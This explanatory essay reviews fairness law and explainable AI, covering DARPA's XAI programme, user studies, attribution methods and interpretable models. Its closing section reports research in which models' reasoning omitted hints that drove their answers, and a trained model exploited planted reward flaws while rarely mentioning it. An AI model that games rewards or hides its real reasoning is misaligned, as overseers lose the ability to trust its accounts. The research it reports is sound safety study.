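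One explanation is that such work is hard to fit into a computer scientist's job. For *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists in Europe who study fairness. Funders and conferences increasingly wanted them to work with other disciplines, but it was unclear what this meant in practice. The scientists also had to win grants, find staff, obtain data and produce the papers their own discipline rewards. Ten people, most of them from one European project, can't represent the field, but their account fits the pattern in the papers.

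### The legal position in December 2026

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes many AI systems used in hiring, credit scoring, education and policing as high-risk. Their developers must examine the training data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. If a system keeps learning in use, they must also limit the risk that its biased outputs shape its future inputs, the feedback loop that performative prediction describes. Public bodies and some companies must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it.

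These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU's omnibus law on AI postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act does not specify which fairness criterion a system must meet. Ordinary European discrimination law already covers employers and lenders that use AI, but a rejected applicant may struggle to find out how the system treated other people.

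In the United States the main legal tool has been disparate-impact law, which covers policies that look neutral but harm a protected group without good reason. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps of a case. A rejected borrower shows that a lender approves fewer women than men. The lender replies that it needs its scoring model to predict defaults. The borrower can still win by producing an alternative that serves the lender equally well with a smaller disparity.

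Fairness research bears on the last step. Developers can often build many models that are equally accurate on average but make different decisions about individuals, and some will treat groups more equally than others. By late 2024, several federal and state regulators had told firms to search for these fairer alternatives. The three researchers proved that the search is intractable in the worst case, but in their experiments, generating models at random sometimes reduced disparities without reducing accuracy.

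They also showed why a court can't rely on measures of accuracy and disparity alone. Suppose a plaintiff proposes a rule that approves exactly those past applicants who repaid and everyone who has applied since. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it. A court therefore has to judge whether an alternative would reasonably be expected to work on future applicants.

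The federal government has since withdrawn its support for this approach. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible and told agencies to make enforcing it a low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. But an executive order cannot repeal a statute, and Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991. Private lawsuits also continue. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates for many employers.

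Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have made evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an applicant challenges an automated system. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but its legislature postponed the law and, in May 2026, replaced it before it took effect. The narrower replacement relies mainly on notices and a right to human review, and applies from January 2027.

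### Company image or public tools

Critics have long argued that the field served the companies it studied. Google and Facebook helped fund the 2018 conference. In 2019 Rodrigo Ochigame, who had worked on AI ethics at MIT, wrote that technology companies had promoted academic work on "ethical AI" to avoid legal restrictions. Several respondents to the *Four Years of FAccT* questionnaire warned of "fair-washing", in which a company uses a narrow definition of fairness to excuse what it already does, and one complained that some questions are hard to ask inside industrial research.

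The emphasis on technical tools and the neglect of regulation fit these critics' account. But Fahimi's interviews suggest that academic careers could have produced the same pattern without pressure from companies. The field has also embarrassed its sponsors. *Gender Shades* named Microsoft and IBM, and the retest named Amazon. In 2021 FAccT suspended Google's sponsorship after the company's bitter split with Timnit Gebru, who had co-written *Gender Shades* and then led AI ethics research there.

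Defenders of the field say it gave regulators the tests and vocabulary they now use, which is partly true. Its stronger claims are to the search for less discriminatory models, which regulators took up after computer scientists and lawyers had shown that such models often exist, and to the practice of testing a product separately on each combination of race and sex. New York's impact ratio is not an example, because US employment guidelines adopted a similar measure in 1978, long before the workshop. The error-rate criteria that so many researchers worked on have not become a general legal standard in Europe or the United States.

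## Explainable AI: the DARPA programme and the evidence from users

The 2014 fairness call had asked for classifiers that are easy to interpret. In August 2016 the defence agency DARPA asked for proposals on a broader version of that problem, which it called explainable AI, or XAI. David Gunning, who created the programme, presented the plan to prospective bidders in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016). Machine-learning models were becoming more useful but were hard for people to understand, and he thought this would limit how the armed forces could use them.

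The programme was meant for end users, the people who have to act on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of its recommendations to follow up or an operator deciding which missions to give a drone. DARPA wanted them to understand the system, "appropriately trust" it and manage it effectively. Appropriate trust is a harder goal than trust, because the user has to rely on the system when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

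### What DARPA paid for

Eleven teams built systems, and Gunning expected to pay each between $800,000 and $2 million a year. DARPA suggested three strategies:

- *Deep explanation* changes a neural network so that it learns features people can recognise, or produces explanations along with its answers.
- *Interpretable models* have a structure that a person can follow, such as a list of rules.
- *Model induction* treats a finished model as a black box, observes how its output changes with its input, and builds a simpler model that approximates it.

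A twelfth team, led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, was to summarise what psychologists know about explanation and turn it into a computational model that could predict how good an explanation would be. The evaluator was the Naval Research Laboratory, which was independent of the teams but, like DARPA, belongs to the Defense Department.

*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes a good plan for testing. People would do the same task under four conditions: with full explanations, with partial explanations, with the same system but no explanations, and with a leading system that could not produce explanations. Comparing the first and third conditions isolates the effect of the explanations. The fourth shows whether making a system explainable has reduced its accuracy. The evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, understanding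 of the system, task performance and trust.

The programme ended in 2021, and its managers and lead evaluator published a retrospective that year. They had an interest in its success but were frank about several changes of plan.

| Plan in 2016 | Outcome by 2021 |
|---|---|
| Techniques that make models more explainable and keep them accurate | Many techniques, but no universal solution |
| A summary of psychological theories of explanation | Delivered |
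| A computational model that predicts the quality of explanations | "A bridge too far"; the team produced descriptive models instead |
| Common test problems for all the teams | Dropped in favour of a wider variety of problems |
| A software toolkit | Delivered as a public collection of code, papers and reports |

Because the programme dropped its common test problems, nobody can say which team's technique worked best. The evaluators instead scored the design of each team's user studies, which improved the experiments but did not make their results comparable.

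About 12,700 people took part in these studies, some 10,800 of them unsupervised, for example through crowdwork websites. In 2021 Turek, then the programme's manager, summarised the lessons in *Explainable AI (XAI)*. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only on tasks hard enough for people to need the help, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make people do worse. In one study, radiologists looked at examples chosen to explain how an algorithm detected collapsed lungs. They became better at predicting the algorithm's answer than at predicting whether the patient had the condition.

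DARPA had assumed that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. The managers found some evidence that accuracy and explainability can support each other, because training a system to explain its decisions also gives it more information to learn from. Turek's example instead used explanation methods to check whether an image classifier was using the right evidence, and to correct its answer if not. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on pictures of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. These are small gains on selected examples, and the managers acknowledged that the effect may not hold in all cases.

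The techniques count as "solved in a narrower form" because researchers can now produce many kinds of explanation for accurate models but have no method that suits every user and task. Whether the explanations describe the models correctly is a separate question. The computational model of explanation is still "open".

A DARPA-funded team at Oregon State University compared two ways of explaining an AI that played a simple strategy game. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues divided 124 people into four groups. One group saw a map of what the AI focused on, one saw bars showing its expected rewards, one saw both and one saw neither. Participants tried to predict 14 of the AI's decisions and then described how it worked. Only the people who saw both explanations gave significantly better descriptions than those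 who saw neither. Success at prediction varied widely from one decision to the next in all four groups, and nobody seemed to improve with practice.

The team had more success when it changed how people used the explanations. In a later experiment, all participants had the same explanations, but some also followed a review procedure adapted from the US Army. They predicted what the AI would do, recorded what it did and explained why. Those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the AI's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found more of its ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

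### Whether explanations improve decisions

Experiments on explanations often disagree, so meta-analyses, which pool many experiments, are a better guide. They usually express an effect as the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People working with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Explanations made no significant difference to either result. The shortfall was 0.25 in experiments with explanations and 0.21 in those without. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggested that researchers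 spend less effort on explanations and more on how to divide work between people and AI.

That comparison is indirect, because experiments with explanations may differ from the others in many ways. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) used only experiments with a suitable control group. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. The gain over the same kind of advice without explanations was only 0.09, based on 7,706 participants. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with explanations would do better than about 54% of the people who got advice alone.

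Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from poor randomisation or selective reporting. The gain was 0.28 in the high-risk studies and 0.05 in the low-risk ones, where it was no longer statistically significant. Haag also found an effect of 0.11 for explanations that score the importance of each input, 0.07 for those that show similar cases and −0.02 for those that show what would have changed the answer, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

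Most of these experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) studied generative AI by having AI agents search the literature and extract 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. This time, the gain over people alone was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. The researchers call this finding exploratory. They tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, and the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The finding is a good reason to run new controlled experiments with current models, but it does not overturn Haag's result.

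Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from medicine. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists were 79.9% accurate with an AI's predictions alone and 82.7% accurate when they also saw explanations. But 20 of them did worse with the explanations, and 22 did no better. Reviews of medical studies disagree. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnoses in 23 of 34 studies, while *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found improvements in 5 of 13, no effect in 6 and harm in 2. The reviews may disagree partly because the studies made different comparisons. In one of the imaging review's successes, the accuracy of neurosurgical diagnosis rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with help from an AI that gave explanations, but the gain may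 have come from the AI's answers rather than its explanations.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the weak results. It found that only 10 of the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis included conditions where people learned the right answer after each case. Without this feedback, people have little chance to find out when an explanation indicates a good answer. Where experiments gave explanations without feedback, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.31. Where they gave both, people with AI did better by 0.30, although the uncertainty range included zero. None of the experiments varied the feedback itself, so this is a promising hypothesis with little direct evidence so far.

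### Over-reliance on wrong advice

Average performance can also hide over-reliance, the problem DARPA most wanted to solve. People over-rely on an AI when they accept advice they should have rejected. Explanations are supposed to prevent this by exposing bad reasoning, but they can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. If an AI gave these users 100 recommendations, 80 of them right, they would reach the right answer in about 64 cases without explanations and 67 with them. The improvement would come from agreeing more often with an AI that is usually right, since the users would be no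 better at catching its 20 mistakes.

Explanations may also take the place of people's own checks. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants liked the explanations, which did not significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that participants looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations did not help people outperform the AI. Of the 80 people who saw only its predictions, 24 were more accurate than it was. The share was similar among people who also saw neutral explanations and lower among those who saw explanations written to persuade.

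Turek had reported the opposite from DARPA's studies, that explanations help more when the AI is wrong. Some later work supports this. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people who had misread a radiology report moved towards the right answer after seeing an explanation of the AI's wrong answer, perhaps because it made them reconsider their own reasoning. Cau and Spano (2025) found that the effect depends on the user. When the AI was wrong and had low confidence, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people who do not much enjoy effortful thinking, but increased it among people who do. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), however, a small study, people who had received a wrong prediction were right 33.67% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation.

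How well people work with an AI seems to depend a great deal on what they already know. In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper, people identified birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again 73% accurate, but people were 55% accurate and the two together reached 69%, less than the AI alone. People who are good at a task can probably tell when the AI has made a mistake. Explanations would need to give that ability to people who lack it, which is much harder.

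*Beyond AI advice* (2026) tested a procedure that replaces AI advice. A person and an AI judge each case independently, and a second person decides the case if they disagree. The procedure was more accurate than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It failed on hotel reviews, where people were barely better than chance. It needs extra human labour, but nobody has to judge an explanation.

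As of December 2026, the verdict on appropriate trust is "open". Explanations sometimes help people judge an AI, but researchers can't yet reliably predict when.

### A field that seldom tested its claim

DARPA required its teams to test explanations on people, but most researchers in the field did not do so. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable AI from the previous decade. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested a test with people. The researchers read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of all the papers, included some kind of human study.

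The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms included phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", but not "user study", a very common name for such an experiment. The search would also have missed any study that the abstract did not mention. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the share to only 7%. They also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, in which only one in five had tested a method with users. That survey probably better reflects the field's more prominent work.

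Many of the human studies were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and many relied on students although the intended users were doctors, pilots or security experts. Some researchers only asked participants whether they found the system explainable. This is poor evidence, because users in DARPA's programme preferred explanations even when these did not improve their decisions.

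One reasonable objection to the count is that not every paper needs a user study. A theorist who proves a limit on what explanations can do has no reason to recruit anyone. An engineer who uses an explanation to find a fault in a model can show that the fault was real. Researchers can also test whether an explanation matches a model's behaviour without asking anybody to read it. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes judging explanations by the decisions they could improve. If even a perfectly rational user could not decide better with an explanation, testing it on ordinary users would be a waste of money.

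The objection is right about individual papers, so the 0.7% figure is a poor measure of how many did something wrong. But it doesn't excuse claiming that a method helps people understand a system without testing it on people. It also doesn't excuse the field as a whole, because having some researchers invent methods and others test them works only if the inventors respond to the tests. Researchers had published thousands of papers over nearly a decade, but Haag found just 27 articles with suitable experiments on classification, the most studied kind of task. The field could grow this way because a new technique needs only a computer and a dataset, while a good user study needs experts' time and may produce a disappointing result.

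### The right to an explanation

European lawmakers acted before the evidence was available. The EU's 1995 data protection directive gave people the right to learn the logic behind certain automated decisions about them. Its successor, the GDPR, became law in April 2016, four months before DARPA's call, so the field did not create the demand for explanations.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Its preamble mentions such a right but isn't binding. The binding text gives people "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a solely automated decision significantly affects them.

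The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of this dispute on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her finances too weak. The court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand them. If the agency claimed that the information contained trade secrets, it had to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

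The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and in 2017 a group of lawyers and computer scientists had proposed it to serve the purposes of the GDPR. In Haag's analysis, counterfactual explanations did not improve the accuracy of people receiving AI advice. But a refused customer who learns that a higher income would have changed the result can use that to check whether the agency recorded her income correctly.

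The AI Act adds a right for cases where a person makes the decision with the help of a high-risk AI system. Anyone significantly harmed by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The Act also requires developers to design high-risk systems so that their overseers can stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The user studies found this same danger, and awareness alone may not prevent it. Because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems, courts have had little chance to decide what "clear and meaningful" requires. Neither law requires an organisation to test whether people understand the explanations it gives them.

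## Explainable AI: do the explanation methods describe the model?

An explanation can help its users, or at least please them, without correctly describing the model. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 user studies and found that explanations made people feel they understood a system better but had mixed effects on their actual understanding. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what drives the model's output. Looking at an explanation is a poor way to judge its faithfulness, because how sensible it seems is not a reliable sign of whether it is true.

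Most of the field's best-known techniques are attribution methods, which score how much each input feature contributed to an output. A feature may be a word, a pixel or an entry in a loan application.

### A simple model of one prediction

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME. It approximates a complicated model with a simple one, but only in the neighbourhood of a single prediction. For a program that sorts messages by topic, it works as follows:

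1. List the words in the message.
2. Make several thousand copies of the message, each with some words deleted at random.
3. Run the program on every copy and record its output.
4. Give more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to the weighted outputs, using only a few words, perhaps ten. The weight of each word is its score.

LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*). The first term measures how badly *g* reproduces the original model *f* on the copies, with each copy weighted by its closeness π. The second term penalises the complexity of *g*.

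Ribeiro and his colleagues applied LIME to a program that distinguished messages about Christianity from messages about atheism with 94% accuracy on test data. LIME showed that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Nobody could have told from the accuracy score that the program had learned a quirk of the collection.

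LIME has the advantage that users can measure how well the linear model fits the copies. The fit is sometimes poor because the original model is far from linear even near the example. The choice of features can also rule out a good explanation. If a program labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of image patches will explain why. And because LIME deletes words at random, a second run can give different scores. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made their method fairly robust to this variation, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) found that the sampling adds uncertainty that users should not overlook.

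DARPA hoped for "model induction", a readable approximation of any black box. That goal counts as "solved in a narrower form", because LIME approximates one prediction at a time, not the whole model.

### Sharing out the credit

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took their method, SHAP, from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had worked out how to divide a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is there. SHAP treats the features as the members and the model's output as the earnings. With *M* features, the score of feature *i* is

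φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)].

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that does not contain *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are known. The first bracket is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. The second is what feature *i* adds to the output when it joins *S*.

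Suppose a model outputs 0 when neither of two features is present, 10 with only the first, 0 with only the second, and 20 with both.

| Order in which the features arrive | Added by the first feature | Added by the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 10 | 10 |
| Second, then first | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 5 |

The features receive 15 and 5, which add up to the output of 20. Lundberg and Lee showed that, once *v* is fixed, Shapley's method is the only additive one with three properties: the scores add up to the output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's score does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before. LIME's usual settings can violate the first or third property.

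The formula needs the output for every set of features, and 20 features have more than a million sets, so in practice SHAP estimates the scores. A deeper problem is that most models can't run with a feature missing, so someone has to choose how to define *v*(*S*). Suppose a lender's model uses only annual pay, but the data also contain monthly pay, and an applicant's high pay raises the output by 10 points. If SHAP fills in missing values from other applicants at random, annual pay gets all 10 points. If it infers missing values from the known ones, annual pay can be calculated from monthly pay, so each gets 5 points, even though the model never uses monthly pay.

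Both answers are correct Shapley values, for different definitions of *v*. A lender who wants to know whether its model uses a forbidden feature needs the first definition. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind and propose a checklist for reporting them.

### Saliency maps and their sanity checks

For images, the usual explanation is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) computed it from the gradient, the rate at which the network's score for a class, such as "dog", changes with each pixel. A tiny change to a bright pixel would affect the score a great deal. They also used the maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, but they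 had trained their network without giving it the locations of objects in the images. The maps therefore contain information about where an object is.

Raw maps tend to be noisy, so researchers developed many variants. One variant, Grad-CAM, works on a late layer of the network, whose channels respond to larger patterns. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) explains that Grad-CAM averages the gradients in each channel to get a weight, adds up the weighted channels and keeps the positive part. Guided backpropagation discards negative signals as it traces the score back to the pixels, which produces sharp, attractive pictures.

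In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the network at all. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until nothing it had learned remained. A map that describes the network should then change greatly. Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed greatly, but guided backpropagation produced nearly the same picture throughout. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels, and guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines without any training.

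Some other methods, such as Integrated Gradients, gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. After the team randomised several blocks of layers, its map still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its scores, which indicate whether a pixel counts for or against the class, no longer matched the originals. The method multiplies its gradients by the image itself, so the image's shapes appear in the map regardless of what the network has learned.

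Later work weakened the case for using the test to rank methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depends on the task, and guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues proved that random noise scores extremely well because it never resembles an earlier map. They also compared methods by blurring the regions that each marked as important and measuring how the prediction changed. By this measure, guided backpropagation clearly beat plain gradients.

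Passing the test therefore proves little, but failing it is more informative, at least when the map looks the same after every layer is randomised. Binder and colleagues point out that a network with only its top layers randomised still ignores some parts of an image, so a faithful map should keep some of its structure. This does not explain a map that looks the same when no learned weights remain. Researchers have no agreed standard for settling such disputes. At a 2025 seminar, Timo Speith reported that 160 publications had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations (Stumpf, Teso and Daly, *Explainability in Focus*, 2025).

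Even a saliency map that accurately shows where a network is sensitive explains only part of how it classifies an image, because the map leaves out what the network does with the highlighted regions. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of a photograph of a husky for which the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map for "transverse flute". Neither map shows why the network chose one label over the other.

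### What the scores cannot reveal

In the two-feature example, the second feature's score is 5, but removing it from the full set would lower the output by 10. People often want to know exactly this kind of thing, how the output would change if a feature changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that for some questions of this kind, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and similar methods can do no better than guessing. The theorem has four conditions:

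- The method is *complete*: the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a set of comparison examples, called the baseline.
- The method is *linear*: if the model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- The possible models are flexible enough to behave in either of the ways the user wants to tell apart, and to follow simple bent lines elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
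- The feature varies continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.

A case with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Suppose a credit score depends only on years in a job. An applicant with ten years scores 50, and the baseline of zero years scores 0, so any complete method must give the feature 50 points. In one model that fits these facts, the score rises by 5 points every year, so an eleventh year would raise it to 55. In another, the score reaches 60 at eight years and then falls by 5 points a year, so an eleventh year would lower it to 45. The attribution is the same for both models, so the applicant can't tell from it whether staying another year would help.

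Bilodeau and colleagues proved that such pairs exist for any two behaviours the user wants to distinguish. As a result, any rule that relies only on the attribution must satisfy

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

If the rule flags every falling model at least 70% of the time, it also wrongly flags at least one rising model at least 70% of the time. In the worst case, it does no better than flagging each model at random with 70% probability.

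This is a worst-case result, so attributions might still work on the models people actually train. The team checked this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, did much better on some of the tabular data but no better on images. Researchers have relied on inferences like these from attributions. A study of cancer trials, for example, took Shapley values near zero as a sign that certain eligibility rules had no effect on patients' survival.

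Despite the theorem, attributions correctly describe linear models, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently small change. Anyone who can run the model can also answer a specific question by changing the input and looking at the output. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether ten features matter, with no false alarms and a better than 90% chance of detecting a real effect, but the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features. Scores for groups of features may also help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that single-feature scores can fail even for very simple functions of correlated features, while grouped scores can succeed.

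If the scores must be complete and linear, no single all-purpose set can show how a flexible model will react to changes, so the verdict on that goal is "shown impossible as posed". Lundberg and Lee had presented completeness, which they called local accuracy, as a desirable property, but it is one of the conditions that make the goal impossible.

### Models simple enough to read

The 2014 call for the NeurIPS workshop asked for "expressive yet easily interpretable classifiers", which would need no separate explanation. Rudin (2018) made the best-known case for them in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, arguing that an explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because a perfect one could replace the black box. An explanation can also reproduce a model's predictions using different features. ProPublica had fitted COMPAS scores with a statistical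 model that included race, but Rudin pointed out that this did not show that COMPAS itself used race. Her objection does not apply to the unequal error rates, which ProPublica had counted directly.

Her main example is a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest in three cases:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences.
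- The person has more than three prior offences.

An algorithm called CORELS found these rules by minimising the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, another rule has to correct at least 1% of the predictions to be worth adding. On the Florida data, the three rules are about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 inputs. Longer forms are also more likely to contain a mistake. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one error.

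COMPAS is a weak comparison, however, because experts designed it without machine learning and it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret. A better test compares readable models with the strongest alternatives. Many of these tests use additive models, which learn a curve for each feature, and sometimes a surface for each of several pairs of features, and add up the results. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), an additive model scored 0.8430 for predictive performance, while four black boxes scored between 0.8430 and 0.8440. The additive model processed 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, and the best-scoring black box took over 19 minutes.

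Readable models do not always perform as well as black boxes, even on tabular data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.900 for a readable additive model and 0.917 for a black box. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The paper defends the use of black boxes with explanations, because additive explanations of its black box recovered most of what the readable model would have shown. That probably worked because much of what the black box had learned was additive. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites research in which readable models were somewhat less accurate on 16 drug-research tasks, and a study of public-policy data that found no direct trade-off between readability and accuracy.

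Readable models lose more accuracy when the outcome depends on many features in combination, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026). Images and text are typical cases, because one pixel or word means little without the others. Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in computer vision, but thinks designers can build some readability into these networks without losing accuracy. No model that a person could read in full can write an essay or a computer program.

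Some of these models may also be hard to read. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) objects that the surfaces in leading additive models are often too irregular for anyone to check against what they know, and shows that models with much simpler surfaces are nearly as accurate. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 tabular datasets. For classification, no method was reliably best, and the properties of a dataset did not predict which would do best, so a developer has to try several.

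The workshop's question counts as "solved in a narrower form". Readable classifiers are often as accurate as black boxes on tables with meaningful columns, which include much of the data used in credit scoring and criminal justice. This finding does not cover images or language.

### When the model writes its own explanation

While DARPA's teams had designed special networks to explain their own answers, large language models do this on request. Many also write out their reasoning before they answer, called a chain of thought. But this text is also an output of the model, and ordinary training does not guarantee that it describes the computation behind the answer.

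For some purposes, an explanation may not need to describe the model. At the 2025 seminar, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect how the model reached it. A reader can check the argument's facts and logic, which is enough to judge whether an answer is right but not whether an applicant's name influenced a hiring model.

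Researchers can measure faithfulness in the stricter sense by planting a cause and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), a team at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. The team also trained a model in six environments where it could earn rewards by exploiting a planted flaw. It learned to do so on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six environments, its reasoning mentioned the exploit less than 2% of the time.

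Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) asked models pairs of questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a plausible argument each time, so something other than the argument probably determined the answers. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13% for GPT-4o mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

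Stated reasoning seems to be more reliable when a model can't solve the task without it. If a hint gives away the answer, a model can use it without writing out any steps. In the summer of 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, separately tested harder tasks that required written steps. On those tasks, the reasoning usually showed what the model was doing, and models had difficulty hiding it.

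Another check is to look inside the model. Interpretability research does this, and it has become a programme within AI alignment. In 2025 Anthropic researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, its explanation was the method taught in school, carrying the one, which did not match what they had traced.

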